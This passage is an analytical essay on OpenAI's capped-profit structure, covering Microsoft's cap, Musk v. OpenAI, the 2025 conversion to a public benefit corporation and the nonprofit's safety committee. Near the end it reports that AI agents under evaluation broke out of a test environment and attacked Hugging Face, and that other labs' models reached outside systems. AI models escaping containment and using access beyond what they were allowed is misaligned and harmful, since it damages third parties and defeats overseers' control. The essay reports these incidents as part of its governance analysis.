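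The Information reported in 2026 that Microsoft and OpenAI had capped total payments under their revenue share at $38 billion, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and OpenAI Set Reported $38 Billion Cap on Revenue Sharing*. The 20% share runs through 2030 and replaces open-ended terms, Particle.news added. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion of revenue. The reported limit is nearly twice the return cap on Microsoft's original investment, and it came only after OpenAI had removed the caps on investors' profits. Money above the limit stays with OpenAI and its shareholders, whereas profits above the earlier caps would have gone only to a charity.

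### Schizer's criticism and Nadella's reply

Schizer told the jury that a charity may bring in investors to help it attract talent, but has to protect its own economic interests and should avoid a structure that "makes other people rich but doesn't sufficiently fund the nonprofit". He calculated that the nonprofit's $6.08 billion was 2.22% of the $275 billion, and that Microsoft's $92 billion was about 15 times as much. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important.

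Microsoft got worse terms than the nonprofit, relative to the contributions the agreement recorded. Its $13 billion was about 214 times the nonprofit's $60.8 million, but its cap was only 15 times as high. Schizer's objection therefore depends on whether $60.8 million undervalued the nonprofit's contribution. It may have, since the nonprofit had paid for the early part of OpenAI's research on large language models, and Nadella testified that he and Scott chose to invest because they found that research more promising than other approaches.

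The comparison also leaves out the nonprofit's right to the surplus, which had no limit. Schizer separately pointed out that each 20% increase for investors would reduce what the nonprofit might eventually receive. This is the more serious criticism, because a charity can reasonably accept a small early share in exchange for everything above a fixed amount, but the exchange becomes less valuable if that amount keeps rising. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI called three experts to rebut Schizer's testimony. The case ended on the question of timing, so the court never decided whether the terms were fair.

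Nadella answered that Microsoft could have lost everything, and told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" He added that Microsoft had spent heavily on OpenAI beyond the $13 billion and had relied on a start-up for technology it could have developed itself.

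The court documents support what he said about the first investment. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead. In an internal debate in early 2018, Microsoft's head of AI research told colleagues that he had seen no immediate breakthrough when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. Ignoring the wait for a return, an investor who will either reach the cap or lose everything needs a one-in-twenty chance of reaching a 20x cap to break even on average, or a one-in-six chance with a 6x cap.

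Risk is a weaker justification for the 2023 terms, which account for $60 billion of the $92 billion. ChatGPT was already approaching 100 million users, and Microsoft had released its first product based on OpenAI's models a year and a half earlier. OpenAI was still losing money, so Microsoft could reasonably ask for more than its principal back. But a return of six times its investment already compensated Microsoft for the chance of failure, and the agreement added 20% a year on top of inflation for as long as OpenAI took to pay.

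## Who can enforce or change a cap

Not for Private Gain (2025), the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. Four months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to let Microsoft's cap grow by 20% a year. The testimony could still be accurate, because a contract binds its parties only until they agree to change it. Investors gain from a higher cap, as do employees if their own caps rise, but the charity loses. A cap therefore lasts only while the charity's directors are able and willing to defend it.

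### How the nonprofit controlled the business

OpenAI's 2019 business was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money. According to Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the nonprofit kept control after it let investors in through OpenAI GP, a small company it solely owned. OpenAI GP acted as the general partner and also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested. The nonprofit owned 50% or less of that subsidiary, but its control came from OpenAI GP's two roles, so investors could not outvote it however much money they put in.

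Investors and employees also agreed in writing that OpenAI's duty to its charter, a published statement of its principles, came before their returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI warned them in a purple box at the start of the paperwork that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to. In the subsidiary's operating agreement, OpenAI added that investors could lose everything they put in. It advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence existed.

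An investor who had signed these terms could hardly sue the board over a delayed product or a missing payout. But the terms did not stop a board from giving investors more than it had to.

OpenAI's main safeguard against being too generous to investors was a rule that barred directors with stakes in the partnership from voting on payouts and other conflicts between investors and the mission. Raising a cap creates the same conflict, since any extra money for investors would otherwise go to the charity. However, the rule did not cover directors' interests in companies that did business with OpenAI. Directors with no stake also would not lose any of their own money by agreeing to a higher cap.

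Tax law gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, even if Jones is right that it did not require a cap. The partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of other partners' profits and required contracts with the nonprofit to be on market terms or better. According to Aprill and colleagues, these terms echoed a 2004 IRS ruling that did not apply to OpenAI. In the ruling's example, a university owned half of a teacher-training business but kept sole authority over the curriculum and the instructors. In a case about a hospital group, a federal appeals court wrote that it would presume a partnership served charitable purposes if the charity kept control.

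### Bargaining over a cap

A company that needs billions of dollars for computing has to raise money repeatedly, and investors can try to renegotiate the cap in each round. New investors can buy uncapped stock in rival developers, so they ask for looser terms. The charity's board must then either loosen the cap or accept that the company will have less money to compete.

Suppose a company's caps, including those it offers in a new round, total $200 billion, and the charity receives everything the company pays out beyond that. With the new money, the company will pay out $600 billion over its life. Without it, the company will fall behind and pay out only $250 billion. The investors demand that the total of the caps rise to $500 billion. A few years later the company needs money again, and the next investors demand $850 billion.

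| Outcome | Total payout | Total of the caps | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: investors accept the existing caps | $600 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Round 1: charity agrees to higher caps | $600 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| Round 1: investors leave | $250 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| Round 2: investors accept the existing caps | $900 billion | $500 billion | $400 billion |
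| Round 2: charity agrees to higher caps | $900 billion | $850 billion | $50 billion |
| Round 2: investors leave | $520 billion | $500 billion | $20 billion |

If the charity believes that the investors will otherwise leave, it should give in both times, because $100 billion is better than $50 billion and $50 billion is better than $20 billion. After both concessions, its surplus starts at $850 billion instead of $200 billion. A payout of $900 billion would then bring it $50 billion, compared with $700 billion under the original caps.

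The charity's position is stronger if the investors may be bluffing. If *p* is the probability that they would really leave, refusing in the first round is worth on average, in billions of dollars:

400(1 − *p*) + 50*p*

This exceeds the $100 billion on offer whenever *p* is below about 86%, so a board that cared only about money should refuse unless it is very confident that the investors mean what they say.

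Real boards have reasons to be more cautious. A developer that runs out of money also loses its influence over how AI develops, which matters to a charity with OpenAI's mission. If the company failed, the directors would be publicly blamed, but few people would notice the loss of a surplus that might never have arrived. The directors also depend on the company's managers to tell them how much money it needs and what the surplus might be worth. Weiss argues that outside directors, even expert ones, can rarely match the founders' knowledge of the technology.

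The public would benefit from the surplus above the cap but takes no part in negotiating the cap. Investors, managers and staff can each estimate what a higher cap would be worth to them, while a member of the public stands to lose a tiny share of a distant and uncertain surplus and usually doesn't know the terms. Only the charity's directors represent the public's interest, and the other parties all put pressure on them.

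### The funding condition of October 2024

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the funding depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. OpenAI later confirmed part of this in a court filing quoted in Not for Private Gain. It told the court that investors in its recent rounds had insisted on conditions in case it failed to "simplify its capital structure". Some could then withhold money they had promised, and others could take their money back with interest. The passage did not mention removing the caps, but just before it OpenAI complained that investors were less familiar with its capped profit interests than with its competitors' stock.

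A condition like this is harder to resist than an ordinary request because the company may have spent the money by the deadline. If the whole $6.6 billion had been repayable at 10% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, OpenAI would have owed about $8 billion after two years, twice the revenue it expected for 2024. By accepting the money, OpenAI therefore settled much of the later argument about the caps. The letter's signatories asked whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved a round with these conditions, and what information it had at the time.

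The threat of repayment probably weakened as OpenAI grew. Its valuation rose from $157 billion in that round to $500 billion a year later. Ignoring dilution, $6.6 billion of ordinary stock would have grown to about $21 billion. Investors would have lost by taking their money back, unless a cap kept their stakes worth far less than that. But OpenAI still needed new money, and later investors could set their own conditions.

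OpenAI argued that it needed conventional equity to compete. The signatories answered that its structure "by design, comes with competitive costs" and that OpenAI had not explained why a simpler capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 supported them on that last point, since it kept a degree of nonprofit control while reportedly still removing the caps.

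### November 2023 as a test of formal control

On 17 November 2023, eleven months before the 2024 round, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the decision. The directors learned that using their powers could have bad consequences for them.

Microsoft then announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. Five days after the dismissal, the board reinstated him. Of the four directors who had supported his removal, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it later gave up.

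Weiss uses these events to argue that formal control is only part of the power in a start-up. Venture investors pay in stages, so their influence grows as the company's cash runs down. If they refuse to continue, other investors take it as a warning. Cloud companies supply computing power that a developer can't easily get elsewhere. A celebrated founder can threaten to leave and take staff and investors along. In November 2023, OpenAI's board faced pressure from investors, a cloud company and a founder at once.

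Weiss also explains why directors who care only about the public might give in to an investor. In his example, such directors control a start-up that could add a safety feature to its first product. The feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off funding, forcing the start-up to close, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

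| Product's value to society without the feature | With the feature | What the directors do under pressure | What the pressure costs society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release it without the feature | 10 |

The directors give in only when the product does more good than harm even without the feature. They may therefore be honestly trying to serve the public despite having little bargaining power. Weiss concludes that only "fundamentalists", who would minimise risk above all else, could ignore such pressure completely, and that they would harm society by blocking useful products.

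Weiss's example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat. Closing the start-up would also destroy the investor's own stake, so directors known for refusing might keep both the feature and the funding. OpenAI's board faced a more credible threat, because employees and Microsoft could both have left and lost much less than Weiss's investor would. The employees had been offered jobs at Microsoft, which already held licences to OpenAI's technology.

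The contrary view is that the board caused its own defeat. It announced that it no longer had confidence in Altman but gave few details. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, did not explain publicly that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company until 29 November, after Altman had returned. By then the staff and investors had taken sides. The board had also failed to win over executives who shared some of its concerns. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the board acted, testified in 2026 that Altman had created distrust among senior leaders, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had feared that the company might fall apart.

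A board with a successor in place and a detailed public explanation might have won. That would have shown that formal control is worth having if directors prepare well, though much of the preparation would have meant winning over the people whose informal power Weiss describes. Aprill and colleagues thought the employees' letter would have meant more if the employees had not stood to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

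Defending a cap is easier in one respect than dismissing a chief executive, because the cap stays in force until the directors agree to change it, and they only have to refuse. But employees with capped stakes would gain from its removal, so they have a financial reason to side with the investors. The directors who faced the question in 2024 had also seen what happened to their predecessors. In January of that year, Aprill and colleagues doubted that the new board could advance the charity's purposes or would want to.

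### What the attorneys general can do

If the directors will not defend a cap, few other people have the right to. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, has the most direct authority. According to Aprill and colleagues, its attorney general can ensure that the nonprofit keeps the assets it is entitled to and that its directors carry out their duties, or authorise a private party to bring a claim. California's attorney general may be able to protect charitable assets located there, but Delaware has authority over disputes about the board's membership and internal affairs.

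Former directors might be able to sue on the charity's behalf, though the law is unclear. Delaware lets only a charity's members bring such suits, and the members are often its directors. The IRS can insist that the nonprofit's assets serve a valid charitable purpose, but it is less concerned with whether donors gave for that purpose. So it would have little reason to object if, for example, the nonprofit gave up influence over AI to fund hospitals.

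A right to all profits above the caps is a charitable asset, and a board can't simply give it away. *Not for Private Gain* relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision, which held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. A deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose or assets does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest approve it.

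To apply that rule to a cap, an official would need to know what the surplus was worth and what the charity received in return. In the earlier example, a board that raised the caps to $500 billion either gave up $300 billion or gained $50 billion, depending on whether the investors would otherwise have left. The company's managers, who wanted the deal, have most of the evidence about what the investors would have done.

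Officials may also find out too late. Aprill and colleagues explain that a charity usually has to notify its regulators before it dissolves or changes its purposes. An investment agreement with a higher cap does neither, so it would not trigger this requirement. The public learned of the 20% escalator from the press. Officials who know about a problem may still not act, and Delaware in particular has a "remarkably hands-off" approach to nonprofits.

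Outsiders could more easily challenge the restructuring OpenAI proposed in December 2024 because OpenAI had announced it publicly. In April 2025, the open letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to stop the restructuring. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, and Luigi Zingales, the economist who had called a 100x return almost infinite.

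The letter was mainly about control. The signatories argued that under the existing structure, the nonprofit's directors owed the public a duty that the attorneys general could enforce. If control passed to a PBC, only its shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and they would usually want more profit. They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, and compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

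They wanted the caps to stay and any profits above them to go "exclusively and directly to benefit humanity". They urged the attorneys general to demand OpenAI's internal estimates of those profits, and to ask whether earlier investors would lose their caps too and what the nonprofit would receive in exchange. They acknowledged that the existing safeguards had not stopped managers from trying to remove them. To strengthen the board, they asked for a majority of directors with no direct or indirect interest in the business, and for a staff and budget to match the size of the company.

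In October 2025, the attorneys general announced that they would not object to the final plan, which removed the caps, after obtaining commitments on safety and governance. Not for Private Gain (2026) describes safety and security decisions as "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived". The attorneys general had used their powers mainly to influence who makes decisions at OpenAI, while the investors had pressed for the removal of the caps.

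### Musk v. OpenAI

The most serious attempt at private enforcement came from a donor, Musk. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He abandoned his fraud claims days before the trial opened in April 2026, which left three claims. The first accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donated money for the donor's intended purpose. The second accused them of enriching themselves unjustly, and the third accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

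Musk, who had given $38 million, wanted the court to remove Altman from the board, undo the for-profit structure and order a payment to charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put the sum he sought at $150 billion, while *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) gave a maximum of $134 billion.

A ruling for Musk could have affected far more than the caps. The court would first have had to decide whether his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a trust with enforceable terms and, if so, whether those terms allowed OpenAI to sell investors any claim on its profits, capped or not. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever and that the donations came without conditions. Its lawyers also argued that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled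 it.

At the trial, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who lost her seat, testified about their decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, OPB reported. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe about OpenAI's founding promises. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

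The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for bringing a claim. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had tried to show that any harm to Musk occurred before a cut-off date, which differed for each claim:

| Claim | Cut-off date |
|---|---|
| First | 5 August 2021 |
| Second | 5 August 2022 |
| Third | 14 November 2021 |

Most press reports mentioned a single three-year limit. The first date is exactly three years before Musk filed the federal suit, but the second is only two years before, so that claim evidently had a shorter limit. The jury found that Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

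On 19 May, Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the deadline passed was a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. She said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

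Musk was right that the court had not decided the main dispute. According to The Decoder, the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about deadlines. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI could lawfully raise or remove its caps, or whether a donor can enforce a charity's founding promises. The verdict ended the immediate threat that a court would undo the structure that had replaced the caps, though an appeal could revive that threat.

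All three cut-off dates fall before Microsoft's 2023 agreement and OpenAI's removal of the caps in October 2025. A new claim about the removal alone would therefore have a later deadline, but only someone with the right to sue could bring it. The attorneys general have the clearest right, and they had already said they would not object.

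## The 2025 exchange of capped interests for ordinary stock

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI ended its caps on returns. Investors, staff and the nonprofit swapped their interests in the old business for stock in OpenAI Group PBC, a new public benefit corporation (PBC). According to OpenAI, they all now own the same type of stock, whose value rises in proportion to the company's. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business through a separate class of shares. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI avoided the risk of losing a $20 billion investment from SoftBank by finishing before the end of the year.

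### What each holder received

The stock values below use the $500 billion valuation at closing. The old limits come from the 2023 agreements and leave out later increases.

| Holder | Share at closing | Value of stock | Old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | 26% | $130 billion | $6.08 billion, plus everything above the caps |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | At most $92 billion |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | At most about $177 billion |

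Microsoft came out ahead on paper. Its stock was worth $43 billion more than its old limit, or about $25 billion more than the limit after one 20% increase, and Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI distributing profits. A small part of the stock probably reflects the $750 million Microsoft added in 2024, on terms closer to ordinary equity. The comparison is less exact for staff and other investors, because the 47% includes people who invested after 2023.

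OpenAI's breakdown doesn't separate the first-round investors from the rest of that 47%, so it's unclear how close they came to 100x. Their limit was probably $19.4 billion, which was equal to 3.9% of the company's value at closing and 2.3% at the $852 billion valuation of March 2026. They could plausibly hold that much stock, since the 2023 agreements gave investors other than Microsoft 8% of profits at the main stage of the waterfall. If they do, they now keep gains that the cap would have sent to the nonprofit.

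### The nonprofit's warrant

Besides its 26% stake, the nonprofit received a warrant that pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. According to OpenAI, the further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires, the more stock the nonprofit gets.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The timing is also open to different readings. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, while OpenAI's explanation measures the price at expiry. Under OpenAI's version, the nonprofit would earn nothing from the warrant if the share price rose twentyfold by 2035 but fell to nine times its starting level by 2040.

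A common type of warrant fits OpenAI's description. Suppose it covers *N* shares at a set price *K*, and the nonprofit pays by giving up some of those shares instead of cash. If the share price at expiry is *P*, and *P* is above *K*, the nonprofit receives:

*N* × (1 − *K*/*P*)

At twice the set price it would receive half of the *N* shares, and at five times the set price it would receive four fifths. Like the old right to the surplus, this has the payoff of a call option, but it starts paying at a much higher company value and covers only part of the company.

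A later valuation gives some idea of the warrant's size. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the nonprofit's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which are presumably the warrant. At a 26% stake, the equity figure implies a company worth about $539 billion, and the threshold is roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Assuming a 4.5% interest rate, no dividends and annual share-price volatility of 60%, the Black-Scholes formula values a warrant on about 10% of the existing shares at $26.8 billion. At 40% volatility, the warrant would have to cover about 22% to be worth the same amount.

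If the true figure is 10% and OpenAI is worth $10 trillion in 2040, the warrant would bring the nonprofit about $500 billion, compared with $2.6 trillion from an undiluted 26% stake. The warrant would add substantially to the nonprofit's money, but most of that money would still come from its ordinary stock.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the blogger Ed Zitron obtained, are less helpful. Quartz (2026) reported that they include a combined loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of convertible interests and a warrant liability. The figure doesn't show how much the nonprofit's warrant contributed.

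### When the old claim would have paid more

Suppose OpenAI distributes a total of *D* to its owners over its life, and the caps of investors and staff add up to *C*. Once it had paid the caps, the old structure would have given the nonprofit *D* − *C*. A 26% stake gives it 0.26*D*. The two are equal when:

*D* − *C* = 0.26*D*, so *D* = *C*/0.74

Schizer puts the total for all the capped claims at $275 billion. Subtracting the nonprofit's own $6.08 billion gives a *C* of about $269 billion, so the old claim pays more than the stock once total distributions exceed $363 billion. If every cap had grown by 20% a year for four years, *C* would be $558 billion and the threshold would be $754 billion.

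| Total distributed | Nonprofit's 26% stake | Old claim, initial caps | Old claim, after four increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $26 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $363 billion | $94 billion | $94 billion | $7 billion |
| $754 billion | $196 billion | $485 billion | $196 billion |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $731 billion | $442 billion |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

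The exchange greatly helps the nonprofit if the company is moderately successful. At $100 billion, the nonprofit's stock brings in about fifteen times as much as its old claim would have. At $5 trillion, however, the stock brings in more than $3 trillion less than the old claim would have.

The court documents confirm the 20% increase only for Microsoft. If the other caps stayed fixed, the break-even point after four years would be about $497 billion instead of $754 billion. If every cap kept growing for fifteen years, the break-even point would reach $5.6 trillion. How good a bargain the exchange was therefore depends partly on how long OpenAI would have taken to pay its investors.

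### Why a valuation cannot settle the comparison

OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at closing was above the $363 billion break-even point, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a valuation is today's price for money that may arrive many years from now. If investors want a 15% annual return and expect OpenAI to pay out everything at once in fifteen years, a $500 billion valuation corresponds to an expected payout of about $4.1 trillion. That is far above $363 billion, but below the $5.6 trillion that the nonprofit would need by then if every cap had kept growing.

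An expected payout is also a poor guide to the value of the old claim, which was worth most if OpenAI did much better than expected. With the same fifteen-year delay, a starting value of $500 billion and every cap rising by 20% a year, the Black-Scholes formula gives the old claim a value of about $126 billion if OpenAI's value fluctuates by 40% a year, and $274 billion if it fluctuates by 60%. The nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion and a warrant worth perhaps $27 billion two months later, so it gained from the exchange at 40% and lost more than $100 billion at 60%. If only Microsoft's cap rose, the old claim was worth about $227 billion even at 40%.

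These rough estimates take *C* from the 2023 agreements. Later investors either had caps, which would raise *C*, or had none and would have shared the surplus with the nonprofit. Either way, the old claim is worth less than the table suggests. The table also leaves out the warrant, which would narrow the gap at the highest valuations, and assumes that the nonprofit's share stays at 26%.

### The nonprofit's share after the 2026 funding

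The nonprofit's share fell when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If all the new money bought new stock, the earlier owners kept 730/852 of the company, and the nonprofit's share fell from 26% to 22.3%. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives the same percentage and values the stake at about $190 billion.

The dilution may be happening in stages. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. If OpenAI has not yet issued stock for that part, the nonprofit still has about 23.2%. New stock for employees would lower that figure further.

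In late 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A round that size would reduce the nonprofit's share by less than half a percentage point. A 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion at that valuation, so the nonprofit's stake has more than doubled in value on paper since closing, even though it has shrunk as a fraction of the company.

Dilution lowers the break-even point because the nonprofit gets less of each dollar. With a 22.3% stake, the old claim with its initial caps pays more once distributions exceed about $346 billion. But the new funding would have reduced the old claim too, since OpenAI would have had to offer the 2026 investors something. Issuing shares also raises the company value at which the warrant pays. A tenfold rise in the share price would value the company at $5 trillion with the shares outstanding at closing, and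 at about $5.8 trillion with those outstanding after the March round.

### Money now against a larger surplus later

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argued that the exchange gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He also said that the company had simplified its structure, and he announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", which covers technical ways to reduce AI's risks.

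OpenAI's finances support the argument about timing. Quartz reported that it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, so it had no profits to distribute, and the old claim might have paid nothing for many years. Stock has a price long before a company makes a profit, so its owner can sell some or borrow against it. For a charity that expects the most important decisions about AI within a few years, a smaller sum now could do more good than a much larger one in 2045.

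The nonprofit has spent little of this wealth so far. EconoTimes put its 2025 grants at about $41 million, to more than 200 organisations. The nonprofit announced nearly all of that in December, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that $1 billion was under 1% of its holdings, while American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% a year. On a stake of $190 billion, 5% would be $9.5 billion. A new organisation with few staff can't easily give away that much, and it may have few chances to sell large blocks of stock before a listing. Still, the case for having money early is weaker if most of it stays invested.

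OpenAI also argued that ordinary stock would make it easier to raise capital. The March round was its largest by far, but $110 billion of the $122 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Investors that also supply computing to AI developers, as Amazon and Nvidia do, have the least reason to mind a cap. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had first sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in the autumn round and had secured about $11 billion by December. Uncapped stock evidently did not remove investors' doubts about the price.

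Critics mainly object that the nonprofit gave up the surplus in the futures for which OpenAI had designed the cap. If AI makes one company richer than any in history, the public's share will now be about a quarter or less, instead of nearly everything above a fixed sum. The warrant makes up only part of the difference. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the stake and the warrant together were unlikely to match the expected value of the old claim, and that the comparison should use the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors.

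A hypothetical sale supports the critics. If a buyer had paid $500 billion for the whole company on the day of the exchange, and OpenAI had divided the money under the 2023 waterfall, the nonprofit would have received $231 billion, or $177 billion after one 20% increase in every cap. Both amounts are well above the $130 billion of stock it accepted, though investors who joined after 2023 would have taken part of the difference. OpenAI could answer that nobody was offering to buy the whole company, and that a claim paid last is riskier than ordinary stock.

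The nonprofit received 26% of the company and a warrant, a larger stake than the press had reported it would get. In January 2025 the reported figure was about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The group still objected to the warrant's deadline because it could give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

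### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not publish their own valuation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bases the decision not to object on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers, whom it doesn't name, and approved the terms unanimously. Without the advisers' figures, outsiders can't check whether the price was fair.

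Most of the conditions concern control. The nonprofit holds Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. As long as it holds these shares, the PBC needs its written approval to change the stated mission, sell the company or issue more Class N stock. The nonprofit's board can decide to give up the shares, but must tell the California attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to any material reduction in the shares' rights.

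That notice requirement does not cover ordinary fundraising, so OpenAI can issue stock that reduces the nonprofit's financial share without notifying the attorney general. Previously, it could also agree to a higher cap without giving notice.

On safety and security, the conditions go well beyond what the law requires of a PBC. On these issues, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's.

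In every other area, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests as they would at any PBC. Not For Private Gain criticized the stricter rule for not covering lobbying, for example. It also noted that an unpublished document from September 2024 defines the committee's authority, so the public can't tell what "safety and security" covers.

Not For Private Gain checked twenty of the commitments against public information in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting another eight. It called three potentially noncompliant and rated the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring, but its ratings are fairly cautious, and many of the gaps are due to a lack of published information.

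| Commitment | Public evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors | It still holds the Class N shares |
| The safety committee can halt releases | It had formally asked for two delays |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The charter contains the rule, but a serious security incident raised doubts about how OpenAI applies it |
| The PBC supplies the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs | No sign of staff assigned to oversight |
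| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | OpenAI had not named one |
| The PBC reports publicly each year on its mission | OpenAI had not published the first report, due around the same time |

### The nonprofit's oversight in its first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested two delays of model releases, had caused others by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony that gives no dates or reasons, so the delays could have lasted only days and concerned minor points, or they could have come from serious disputes over dangerous models.

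A much harder test came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was evaluating had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the published investigations, about 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

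Each of these choices concerned matters on which directors may consider only the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the published details strongly suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to other organisations' systems, though in less serious incidents, so poor nonprofit oversight can't be the whole explanation.

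The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it had its own staff. Taylor told the court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description matches the nonprofit's past hiring but is hard to reconcile with its power to stop a release.

Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also serve on the PBC's board, so most of them would be judging themselves when the nonprofit has to decide whether to overrule or replace the PBC's directors. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

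Others besides the group's own lawyers are concerned about this overlap. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit's governance had alarmed charity leaders more than its size did. By then, more than 60 organisations had joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to keep the charity's assets in use for the public.

### The planned stock listing

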